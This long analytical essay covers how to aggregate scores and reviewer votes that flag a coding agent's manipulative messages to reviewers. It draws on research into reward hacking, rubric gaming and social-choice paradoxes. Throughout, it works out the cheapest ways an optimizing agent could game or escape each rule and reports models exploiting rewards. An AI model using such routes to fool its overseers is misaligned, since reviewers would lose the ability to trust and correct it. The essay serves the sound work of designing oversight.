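People also look for the nearest legal alternative when a law blocks a profitable practice. Katz (2010) argues in *A Theory of Loopholes* that most loopholes arise because combining several criteria resembles combining several people's votes. A majority may prefer a new bill to the existing law, an amended version to the bill, and the existing law to the amended version. Someone who proposes the amendment at the right moment can then defeat a bill that most legislators wanted. From this analogy Katz concludes, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, that every law with several criteria is bound to have loopholes. His account differs from the usual explanation, which is that the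 wording of a law never quite matches its purpose.

The analogy is fairly loose for the four rules, which judge each message against fixed cut-offs regardless of what other messages the company considers. It fits the harm and intent scores better, since they depend on which alternatives the assessor compares the message with. But the rules can have loopholes even without a voting paradox, because whenever a rule permits some behaviours and forbids others, there will be an easiest way to get from forbidden to permitted.

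### Real changes and changes in the score

The agent can lower its covertness score by telling the reviewer how it is trying to influence them. It might also change the message in a way that affects the company's test but tells the reviewer nothing new. The rule treats both changes the same way.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, call useful changes "improvement" and other changes "gaming". In their example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark.

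In their example, an hour of studying adds 2 to each of two marks, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to one mark and an hour of copying adds 3 to the other. Cheating or copying is the faster way to raise a single mark, but matching an hour of studying takes 2/3 of an hour of each, or 4/3 hours in total, so the teacher can weight the marks to make studying the best use of a student's time. If cheating and copying each added 5 per hour, matching an hour of studying would take only 0.8 hours. The student could then get the same marks in less time, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could make studying worthwhile.

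The company could measure openness in two ways, for example by asking reviewers what the agent was doing and by having a language model rate the agent's text. If the agent tells reviewers plainly what it is doing, both scores should improve, while a change that improves only one would be less attractive. Using two measures helps only if gaming both takes more effort than being open.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that whenever a scoring rule that never penalizes higher marks can bring about the desired effort, some weighted sum can too. This does not show that weighted scores are better than the all-of rule here, because their student tries to get the highest possible grade, while the agent only needs to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to agents that do not fully know the rule.

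With a pass mark, the optimizer's response also depends on distance from the cut-off. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), those close to the cut-off choose gaming, which is easier but may fail, over improvement, which is harder but certain to work. Those further away choose improvement only if it is easy enough. Message B would be a likely candidate for gaming, since it is only 0.1 above each cut-off. The company could make real openness easier, for example by giving the agent a standard place in each request to state drawbacks.

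Better measurement can raise the escape cost more than a change of rule. Suppose the price of 1 point per step for covertness pays only for a change in the score, and really informing the reviewer costs 5. If the company finds a test that only real openness can affect, the escape costs for the profile of 0.8 on every axis change as follows:

| Rule | Covertness costs 1 per step | Covertness costs 5 per step |
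|---|---|---|
| All-of | 3 | 12 |
| Counting (three) | 15 | 27 |
| Mean (0.55) | 16 | 42 |
| Any-of | 57 | 69 |

Improving the covertness test helps the all-of rule less than it helps the mean, because the optimizer switches to gaming the intent score. Improving the covertness test further would not help the all-of rule until the company also made the intent score harder to game.

When a company can't stop the gaming, it may have to adjust the weights. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, studies scores such as credit ratings, where a borrower can spread spending over several cards to look less indebted without becoming any likelier to repay. In Ball's model, distorting a feature by an amount d costs d²/(2δ), where δ is the person's ability to distort it. If the feature has weight w in the final decision, the person gains wd. The difference between gain and cost is greatest at

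d = w × δ,

so halving the weight halves the distortion.

If everybody distorts a feature by the same known amount, whoever uses the score can subtract that amount and not be misled. But some people are better at distorting features than others, so a good borrower can look the same as a worse one who is skilled at distortion. Ball finds that the most accurate score gives some features less weight than it otherwise would, to discourage distortion, and gives others more, so that the score remains right on average.

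Weights that suit a fixed set of messages may therefore be wrong once the agent is trained against them. Ball's model treats every change in a feature as a distortion, but some of the agent's changes may be improvements. If the company lowers the weight of covertness to discourage gaming, it also gives the agent less reason to be open.

### Harms that no axis measures

Even a rule that is hard to evade doesn't penalize harms outside the four scores. Suppose the company measures harm by financial loss. Reviewers who get used to approving requests may gradually become worse at judging code, and none of the scores would measure this loss of skill. If it also leads to more approvals, training rewards the agent for causing it under all four rules.

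*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an early theoretical model of this problem. In it, people care about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the system can eventually raise the included attributes only by lowering the others.

Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources cap the sum of their squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

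Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four stand at 5. But the objective continues to rise beyond this point. If the lowest possible value is 0, the recommender ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for diversity and well-being. The objective has then risen from 4 to 14.1, while the total has fallen from 17.6 to 14.1.

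Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually drives total value below any given level. The conditions are that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute omitted from the objective can fall far enough. They assume that the system pursues its objective to the limit, which real training often does not do, and they do not show how soon the decline begins.

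*Edge instantiation*, an Arbital article on AI alignment, describes how the solution that scores highest on a stated goal often lies at an extreme that people would not recognise as what they meant. In the example with the mean, the optimizer likewise reduced covertness to zero and left harm and incentive unchanged.

None of this requires the agent to have bad intentions. *EvalSafetyGap* makes the same point about neglected aspects of quality in general. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) suggests a way to find these neglected aspects. A developer lists the aspects of quality that matter for a task, estimates how much people care about each, and compares this with how strongly each affects the reward. The method can reveal that the company's reward barely responds to reviewers' skill, but only if the developer included skill in the list.

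Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to prevent the system from changing the omitted attributes at all, which is difficult when nobody can list them. The second is to revise the objective regularly so that it always contains what people currently care about most. They prove that the second remedy leads to steady improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

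### Different profiles with the same reward

Optimization can also go wrong when every score is valid and the scores leave out nothing important. Messages B and C both have a mean of 0.60, so training on the mean alone favors neither. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed the consequences of such ties in an experiment. They trained models in mathematics and did not test for manipulation, but they combined several scores with fixed weights, as a weighted rule does.

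Each answer received three rewards between 0 and 1, for being correct, for following the required format and for keeping to the desired length. With equal weights, a correct answer that fails on format and length earns the same total as a wrong answer that meets only the format requirement. A wrong answer that meets both the format and length requirements earns twice that total.

In one run, between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the rewards for format and length together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The model had begun to give short, correctly formatted and mostly wrong answers. A correct answer with the right format and length would have earned the highest total, but format and length were easier to learn.

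Once such answers dominated, the model had trouble recovering. The training method generated eight answers to each problem and rewarded each one relative to the group's average. If all eight were wrong but met the format and length requirements, they earned the same total, so the model learned nothing from that problem about answering correctly.

The effect of fixed weights varied with the training algorithm, the model and the weights themselves. In the main experiment, they reduced Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.92% before training to 37.53%. With PPO, a different training algorithm, accuracy was 54.34%. For another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, training with fixed weights raised accuracy from 8.49% to 15.87%. When correctness had twice the weight of each of the other two rewards, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy still fell, but only to 45.92%.

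Yuan and colleagues propose changing the reward weights during training. Their method gives more weight to a reward that is low compared with the others, fluctuates a lot or has stopped improving, and less to one that is already close to its maximum. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 60.72%. A company could use this method to train the coding agent, but it would need to keep the weights for its verdicts fixed, or the same message could count as manipulative one week and not the next.

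An evaluator who averaged the final scores for accuracy, format and length would have picked the wrong model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 75.35 when trained with fixed weights and 66.75 when trained with changing weights, but the version trained with changing weights solved far more of the problems.

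## Using vetoes to limit trade-offs between axes

In the mathematics experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a short, tidy answer could earn enough reward to make up for being wrong. Doubling the weight of correctness reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. A company that finds this trade-off unacceptable can forbid it instead of giving correctness more weight.

### Vetoes, floors and priority orderings

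A veto is a condition that settles the verdict whatever the other scores are. The company could decide, for example, that any message with a harm score of 0.9 or more counts as manipulative. Added to the all-of rule, this veto would catch message A, the open threat, as well as B. A veto can also work in the agent's favour. If any message with a covertness score below 0.1 counted as "not manipulative", a completely open message would pass however harmful it was.

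A floor is a minimum that one score must reach before the others can count. Suppose the company keeps the cut-off of 0.55 on the mean but also requires a harm score of at least 0.2 to flag a message. C is then not flagged, despite its mean of 0.60, while A and B still are. Giving harm a weight of 0.4 produced the same verdicts, but if C's incentive score rose from 0.4 to 0.7, its weighted score would rise from 0.50 to 0.56 and the rule would flag it. With the floor, C can't be flagged while its harm score is below 0.2, however high its other three scores are.

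A strict priority ordering ranks messages by the most important axis and uses the next axis only to break ties. With harm first and covertness second, the order is A, B, C, D, because C and D tie on harm and C is more covert. The company can then flag everything above a chosen point. However, the smallest difference in harm outweighs any difference on the other axes. A message with a harm score of 0.11 and zeros on the other axes would rank above C, even though C is intentional and completely hidden. Grouping harm scores into levels such as low, medium and high makes this less likely but creates new borderline cases.

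Vetoes and strict priority orderings come from decision analysis, the study of choices that involve several criteria. In 1976 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn called preferences noncompensatory if they depend only on which criteria favour each option, not on how large the advantages are. A strict priority ordering fits this definition. A veto departs from it slightly, because it depends on how bad one score is.

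Vetoes are central to the ELECTRE methods, which Bernard Roy introduced in 1968. Their main idea is that one option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on a sufficiently important set of criteria and is not unacceptably worse on any criterion (Ersek Uyanık, 2023, *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*).

In ELECTRE TRI, the version for sorting options into categories, a veto can take effect gradually. Suppose the company clears a message if the axes on which it scores below 0.5 carry at least 70% of the weight. The honest message D is low on three of four equally weighted axes, so its total is 75%. Suppose also that the veto on each axis begins at a score of 0.7 and is complete at 1.0. D's incentive score of 0.9 is two thirds of the way, and because two thirds is less than 75%, the total stays as it is. An incentive score of 0.95 would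 be five sixths of the way, and the method would multiply the total by

(1 − 5/6) / (1 − 3/4) = 2/3.

That leaves 50%, so D would fail. At 1.0 the total would be zero. An honest message would then fail only because training strongly rewarded approvals, which is a good reason not to give incentive a veto.

In 2007 Denis Bouyssou and Thierry Marchant published a simpler model based on the same idea. It needs only a standard for each criterion and a list of "sufficient coalitions", the sets of criteria that are enough for a positive result. According to *An efficient SAT formulation for learning multiple criteria non-compensatory sorting rules* (2017), the model counts an option as fit if it has satisfactory values on a sufficient coalition. The all-of, counting and any-of rules are of this type and differ only in which sets of axes are sufficient.

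### Which side a veto protects

Under both the all-of and any-of rules, scores on some axes cannot offset a score on another. The all-of rule finds manipulation only when every axis scores high, so one low score clears a message, whereas under the any-of rule one high score is enough to find manipulation. A company that lets a message pass only if it is unplanned, open, harmless and unrewarded is therefore using the any-of rule, even though the message must meet all four requirements to pass.

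Voting works in a similar way. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Voting Systems* (2023) defines a veto holder as a voter whose support is necessary, and gives the UN Security Council as an example. When every member votes yes or no, a resolution needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four of the other ten. A permanent member can block any resolution but cannot pass one alone, so the veto protects the default outcome, in which no resolution passes.

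The company therefore has to choose a default outcome before it gives any axis a veto. Article 5 of the AI Act leaves a system legal by default. For changes to payment software, the company might prefer the opposite default and block every message unless it is both open and harmless. That would block A, B and C and allow D.

Allowing a high harm score alone to trigger a verdict of manipulation also changes what the verdict means. If the agent honestly recommends a change that turns out to be disastrous, the company may have good reason to stop the change, but the message was not manipulative. Two separate findings would be clearer, one that the change is dangerous and another on whether the agent manipulated the reviewer.

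### Medical answers that scored higher and got worse

Training rewards usually list signs of quality, so requiring all of them is the strict option, because a single failure counts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) compares this with adding up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. Another model judged each answer against a checklist, and in the standard version the reward was the weighted sum of the criteria met.

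The researchers then had a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the score on checklists like those used for the reward. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

When the criteria were summed, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. It answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and met neither of the two physician-written criteria for the case.

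The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about the same size of change as a paraphrase with the same meaning produced. An answer that lost its key advice but gained one medical term could therefore earn a higher reward.

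The researchers' own method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of medical care, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group counts only if all its criteria hold. Each group also has a failure clause, a veto that cancels the group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The reward is the weighted sum of the groups.

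Grouping criteria changes how much each one adds to the score. Suppose three criteria each carry a tenth of the total weight. In a sum, meeting one adds 0.1 regardless of the other two. In a group, meeting it adds 0.3, but only if the other two also hold. If each of those holds 90% of the time, independently, the criterion adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.24 on average. If each holds 20% of the time, it adds only 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.012. An optimizer therefore gains almost nothing from meeting an easy criterion in a group whose other criteria it usually fails.

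The researchers tested this against several alternatives, with three training runs for each:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Summed with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Summed, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
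| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with one single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. Using different weights recovered none. With the larger model Qwen3-8B, appropriateness was 45.8 under ProRubric and 29.5 under the sum.

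The results do not show that strict grouping is the best remedy. Partial credit, with four levels for each group, did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did one overall score for the whole checklist. Results varied by two or three points between runs, so chance could explain most of the differences among these versions. In all of them, no criterion earns reward on its own.

With all the criteria in one group, the model's answers to a question all earned the same reward about two thirds of the time. As in the mathematics experiment, the model learned nothing in those cases. Coverage was also lower than with several groups.

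With several groups, however, an answer that failed one group could still earn reward by completing another, so adding material still helped. ProRubric's answers grew to 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, and appropriateness remained 17 points below where it had started.

The effect of summing the criteria also varied by subject, lowering appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raising it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites them, recovered 7.5.

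### Gates and unreliable judges

A developer can also let failure on a few essential criteria cancel the whole reward, while scores on the other criteria add up. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a gate for models that work with images and text. The reward is zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or from 0.5 to just under 1 on two or more. Additional criteria can raise the reward only if the answer passes this gate. Across 15 benchmarks, models trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than models whose reward depended only on automatic checks of the final answer. The gate was one of several changes, so these gains do not show how much it contributed.

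Such a gate is sensitive to how the judge uses the scale. Suppose the company makes openness and harmlessness essential, and scores them as 1 minus covertness and 1 minus harm. A, B and C earn nothing because each fails at least one of the two. D also earns nothing, because its score of 0.9 on both means it meets them only partly. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by stretching the scores within each group of answers before applying the gate, so that the best answer can reach 1.

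*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a veto against averaging. During training, the system compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer to look for loopholes. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast and the model returned Python code, because the criterion asked only for "a script". The system responds to a loophole by rewriting the criterion or adding a constraint, and an answer that breaks an added constraint earns nothing. When breaking a constraint only lowered the average, results were worse on all three benchmarks. On InfoBench, a test of following instructions, the score was 82.9 with the veto and 80.8 with averaging.

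The veto made results worse when the constraints were unreliable. Human checkers agreed with 99.1% of the system's decisions about loopholes when it had reference answers, but with only 67.1% when it did not. Without reference answers, the InfoBench score was 77.4, below the 81.2 from ordinary training with no added constraints. Li and colleagues warn that a veto amplifies a badly specified constraint. Other scores can partly offset such a mistake in an average, but not under a veto.

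Strict gates can do worse than a plain sum. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies criteria that deserve credit only if another criterion holds. For example, an answer should earn less for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a plain sum averaged 66.4 on three benchmarks. A strict gate, which removed the credit whenever the prerequisite failed, averaged 64.0, and a soft version averaged 72.6.

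The soft version multiplies a criterion's own score by

p + (1 − p) × r,

where p is the estimated probability that the prerequisite holds and r is the share of credit that remains if it does not. For a strong prerequisite, r is 0.2. Suppose the coding agent scores 0.9 for explaining its test results, but the judge gives only a 0.4 probability that the results are accurate. A sum counts the full 0.9 and a strict gate counts nothing. The soft version counts 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.47. In 300 cases that people had labelled, it kept about 65% of the justified credit, compared with 23% for the strict gate.

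These findings seem to conflict with the medical study, in which strict grouping beat the sum. This may be because the medical judge gave a single verdict on each group, whereas the strict gate combined separate verdicts, so one mistake could remove the credit for every criterion that depended on it. A company could reduce this risk by asking its judge whether a message is both open and harmless, instead of combining two uncertain answers.

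A veto can also apply so often that the agent learns almost nothing from the scores it blocks. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose reward added correctness to four measures of behaviour, such as whether retrieved text supported its answers. The training score rose to about 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The size of this fall is uncertain, because two evaluations of a later version of the agent gave accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma then multiplied the behaviour scores by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises with correctness, and reports that the agent stopped exploiting the reward. But if nearly every answer is wrong, the factor is almost always zero and the behaviour scores have almost no effect on training.

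All these experiments measured the quality of answers, not manipulation, so their figures cannot predict how well a veto would stop the coding agent from misleading reviewers. But any reward that lets high scores on easy criteria make up for a low score on a hard one gives an optimizer a reason to neglect the hard one, and any veto carries the risk that a single wrong judgment decides the outcome. The experiments provide no support for the all-of rule, under which a single low score clears a message, because their vetoes always took reward away from an answer that lacked some sign of quality.

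### A nested rule for the four axes

The company can apply the idea of grouping to its own scores. Intent and incentive concern what lies behind a message, while covertness and harm concern what it does to the reviewer. A nested rule requires something from each pair, and flags a message if

(intent ≥ 0.5 or incentive ≥ 0.5) and (covertness ≥ 0.5 or harm ≥ 0.5).

This rule flags A, B and C but not D, which has a high incentive score but no high score for covertness or harm. A message passes if it is both open and harmless, or both unplanned and unrewarded, and is flagged otherwise.

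The rule also gives the verdicts the company wanted earlier on pairs of axes, which no set of weights could do. Ersek Uyanık gives an exam rule of the same form, under which students pass if they get at least 12 out of 20 in either French or English and in either maths or physics.

If a flagged message must stay flagged when it meets another cut-off, four axes allow 168 possible rules, including one that flags everything and one that flags nothing. Weights can reproduce 150 of them, and the nested rule is among the other 18. With six criteria, weights can reproduce only about 3% of the possible rules.

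The company can solve the problem by giving extra points for combinations of axes. It can give 2 points for each axis that meets its cut-off, add 1 point for each combination of two such axes from different pairs, and flag any message with at least 5 points. A then gets 8 points, B 12, C 5 and D 2.

To escape the nested rule, the optimizer has to bring both axes of one pair below their cut-offs. Starting from 0.8 on every axis, and using the earlier effort values for lowering each score, this takes 3 + 18 = 21 units of effort for covertness and harm, and 12 + 24 = 36 for intent and incentive. Escaping the mean takes 16. Under the nested rule, the optimizer therefore lowers harm, which stayed at 0.8 under the all-of rule, the counting rule and the mean.

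The nested rule also costs more to escape than the mean for each of the three messages that both rules flag. If every test is 90% accurate and errors are independent, it misses far fewer of them than the all-of rule would:

| Message | Escape cost, nested | Escape cost, mean | Chance of a flag, nested | Chance of a flag, all-of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open pressure | 24 | 18 | 90% | 7% |
| B, middling | 7 | 2 | 98% | 66% |
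| C, hidden but harmless | 5 | 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| D, honest | not flagged | not flagged | 17% | 0.09% |

Catching more manipulative messages also produces more false alarms. D's incentive score already satisfies half the rule, so one error on covertness or harm is usually enough to flag it. If the agent sends 900 messages like D, the company can expect about 156 false alarms.

Because training rewarded the agent for approvals, most of its messages may well have a high incentive score. If so, the nested rule amounts to little more than checking whether a message is covert or harmful. That check alone gives the same verdicts on all four messages and has the same escape cost of 21. Intent and incentive change the verdict only when both are low, as they might be if the agent misled someone by accident.

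A high incentive score can also cause the rule to label an honest mistake as manipulation. Suppose the agent openly recommends a change that it has tested properly, and the change later costs the company a lot of money. If the message scores 0.2 on intent, 0.1 on covertness, 0.6 on harm and 0.9 on incentive, it meets the rule through harm and incentive. The company could count harm only if the message is also intentional or covert, which would clear the honest mistake and still catch A. But the optimizer could then avoid the verdict by lowering intent and covertness for 12 + 3 = 15, while harm stayed at 0.8.

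One pair can still compensate for the other, as ProRubric's groups could. A message with the maximum scores for covertness and harm passes if intent and incentive are both 0.49, although its mean is about 0.75. The message might be an accident, but the company's test might also have underestimated the agent's intent. A veto at a very high level of harm would catch such messages, including those that were accidents.

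The choice of pairs also affects the result. If the company pairs intent with harm and covertness with incentive, the four verdicts stay the same and the escape cost rises to 27. But the cheapest escape is now to lower covertness and incentive, which leaves the harm at 0.8, so a higher escape cost is not always an improvement. The comparison with the mean also depends on the covertness test. With the one that only real openness can affect, escaping costs 33 under the nested rule and 42 under the mean.

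### Review and prohibition

False alarms do less damage if a flag only leads to a second review. The company could use the nested rule to decide which messages go to a second reviewer and a stricter rule to decide which to block. Suppose it blocks a message if harm is at least 0.8 and either intent or incentive is at least 0.8. It then blocks the threat in A, sends B and C to the second reviewer, and lets D through.

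Bouyssou and Marchant's model allows several levels of this kind, provided that any combination of axes that is enough for a stricter level is also enough for a milder one. Otherwise the company could block messages that it would not have sent for review. Two levels also suit the different consequences of error, which earlier led to thresholds of 10% for a review and 90% for a fine.

Blocking still needs better evidence than one set of automatic scores. If the tests are 90% accurate, a single error on harm would block D about 9% of the time. Requiring a second, independent harm test to agree would reduce this to about 0.9%. The company would still block about 80% of messages like A and send most of the others to review.

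The consequences in training have to match the two levels. If the agent loses reward only for blocked messages, training can push it to write messages that score just below the blocking threshold. Lowering message A's harm score from 0.9 to just under 0.8 loses 6 points, but the threat then goes to review instead of being blocked. The company can remove this advantage by withholding the reward until the second reviewer approves the message. But the agent's reward then also depends on that reviewer, so training may teach it to use the same tactics on them.

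## Pooling the judgments of several reviewers

A company that fears the agent will win over a single second reviewer can appoint a panel. Suppose five reviewers, none of whom received the original request, judge message B, the rosy summary with the buried drawback. The company uses the all-of rule. One reviewer accepts all four conditions, and each of the others rejects a different one:

| Reviewer | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Incentive | Manipulative? |
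|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Share answering yes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Every reviewer has applied the rule correctly, yet 80% of them accept each condition and 80% reject the verdict. Unlike the earlier assessor who was 80% sure of each condition, these five reviewers may all be certain. The conflict arises because they reject different conditions. If reviewer 1 rejected intent too, 60% of the panel would still accept that condition, but nobody would consider the message manipulative.

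### Two ways of counting votes

Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, describe a criminal appeal on two grounds, a coerced confession and improper jury selection. Judge A accepts only the first ground, judge B only the second, and judge C neither. Two of the three judges would reverse the conviction, but each ground fails by two votes to one, so the conviction stands if the court votes ground by ground. Kornhauser and Sager found this outcome unfair to the defendant, but they also saw an argument for voting this way, since it can help a court treat similar cases alike.

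Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, call this the "doctrinal paradox". A court can reach different results depending on whether it counts votes on the outcome or on each issue. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use the broader term "discursive dilemma", because the same thing can happen to any group that judges connected questions. In their version, a group that takes a majority vote on every question can contradict itself, even if none of its members does.

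### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, asked whether a better method than majority voting could avoid such contradictions. They consider two or more people who judge at least two separate statements, such as "the message is covert" and "the message is harmful", as well as the statement that both are true and its denial. Each person accepts either a statement or its denial but not both, and also accepts whatever follows from the statements they accept. The group's judgments have to meet the same standard. List and Pettit add three requirements for the method:

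- It works for every possible combination of such individual judgments (universal domain).
- It gives everyone equal weight, so the result stays the same if two reviewers swap their judgments (anonymity).
- It treats all statements alike, so if the same people accept two statements, the group accepts both or neither (systematicity).

They prove that no method can satisfy all of these requirements. Together, the second and third mean that whether a statement is accepted depends only on how many reviewers support it. Suppose one of three reviewers finds a message both covert and harmful, another finds it only covert, and the last finds it only harmful. Three statements then have two supporters each: that the message is covert, that it is harmful, and that it is not both.

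The method must therefore accept all three statements or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, it has to accept the opposite of the last one, that the message is both covert and harmful. It then has to accept that the message is covert, which is one of the statements it did not accept.

The argument extends to larger panels with an odd number of members. Each added pair has one reviewer who finds the message both covert and harmful and one who finds it neither, so each of the three statements gains one supporter. In a panel with an even number of members, half can accept that the message is both covert and harmful while the other half deny it. The method must then accept both the statement and its denial, or neither.

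The theorem also applies to methods that require a two-thirds majority. List and Pettit consider systematicity the most controversial of the three requirements. The company has a good reason to drop it, because the all-of rule defines the verdict in terms of the four conditions.

### Voting on the conditions or on the verdict

If the panel votes on the conditions and derives the verdict from the results, it flags message B. This method never produces a contradiction, but the panel must agree on which questions to vote on. Suppose harm requires a loss that is both large and foreseeable. If two of the five reviewers doubt only the size of the loss and two others doubt only that it was foreseeable, each part has 60% support, but only 20% of the panel accept that there was harm. The result depends on whether the panel votes on harm or on its two parts.

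If the panel votes only on the verdict, it clears message B by four votes to one. It avoids contradiction, but only because it makes no joint finding on any condition. The company would learn that the message passed but not why, which would make it harder to judge the next message consistently.

Kornhauser and Sager argue that neither method is always better. They recommend that a court faced with the paradox hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it. A company should probably choose its method before it sees any messages, since reviewers who already know the votes can pick the method that gives the verdict they want.

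The order of voting can have a similar effect, so whoever sets it can decide the verdict. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) examines panels that vote on one statement at a time and let earlier decisions bind later ones. If the five reviewers vote on the four conditions first, they accept all of them and must then flag message B. If they vote on the verdict first, they clear the message, and after accepting three conditions they must reject the fourth, whichever it is.

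Some panels never face the dilemma. According to List and Pettit, majority votes are consistent if an odd number of reviewers can be lined up so that, for every statement, all those who accept it stand on one side of those who reject it. This happens, for example, if each reviewer is stricter than the previous one and rejects everything that reviewer rejected. The middle reviewer then agrees with the majority on every question. Discussion might bring a panel closer to this pattern, but the company can't count on it. The company could also let a chairperson settle any conflict, but that would give the chairperson more weight than the other reviewers.

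### Supermajorities

*When to defer to supermajority testimony* (List 2006) shows how large a supermajority must be to rule out contradictions. The four conditions and the denial of the verdict cannot all be true, although any four of these five statements can. Suppose more than 80% of a panel accept each of the five. Fewer than 20% then reject each statement, and five groups that small cannot include the whole panel. At least one reviewer must therefore have accepted all five statements, which no consistent reviewer would do.

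At exactly 80%, the contradiction is possible, as the votes on message B show. In general, if the largest such set contains k statements, each must have support above

(k − 1) / k.

The four conditions and the denial of the verdict together give k = 5, so more than four fifths of the reviewers must support a judgment. In a panel of five, all five must support it.

Dietrich and List give the exact condition for cases where the required number of votes differs between statements. For n reviewers and k statements, the required numbers must add up to more than n(k − 1). With five reviewers and five statements, the total must exceed 20, so requiring four votes for each statement falls one short. With six reviewers, the total must exceed 24, so requiring five votes for each statement is enough.

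However, a supermajority rule often fails to give an answer. If the company requires unanimity, the panel neither accepts nor rejects any of the conditions for message B, and it reaches no verdict. With six reviewers and a requirement of five votes, four reviewers might each reject a different condition while the other two accept all four. The panel would then accept every condition by five votes to one but reach no verdict, because only two reviewers would vote for a verdict of manipulation and four would vote against.

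A company that always needs an answer can require fewer votes for rejection than for acceptance. For five reviewers, only one such rule satisfies Dietrich and List's inequalities and so always answers every question without contradiction. The panel accepts a condition or the verdict if all five reviewers accept it and rejects it otherwise, so any one reviewer can block a finding of manipulation.

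### Which vote is more accurate

A panel can vote to express what its members want or to find the right answer. Kornhauser and Sager illustrate the first with children choosing between a film and miniature golf, and the second with racing stewards deciding whether one jockey cut off another. The company's reviewers resemble the stewards, so it makes sense to ask which pooling method is right more often.

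Suppose each reviewer judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. A majority of five is then right about a condition 83.7% of the time. If a message really meets all four conditions, the panel finds all of them with probability

0.837⁴ = 49%.

A single reviewer finds all four of intent, covertness, harm and incentive with probability 0.7⁴ = 24%. If five reviewers vote on the verdict, at least three must find all four, which happens only 9% of the time.

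| Method | Flags a message that meets all four conditions | Flags a message that lacks exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 24% | 10% |
| Five, voting on the conditions | 49% | 10% |
| Five, voting on the verdict | 9% | 1% |
| Eleven, voting on the conditions | 72% | 6% |
| Eleven, voting on the verdict | 3% | 0.03% |

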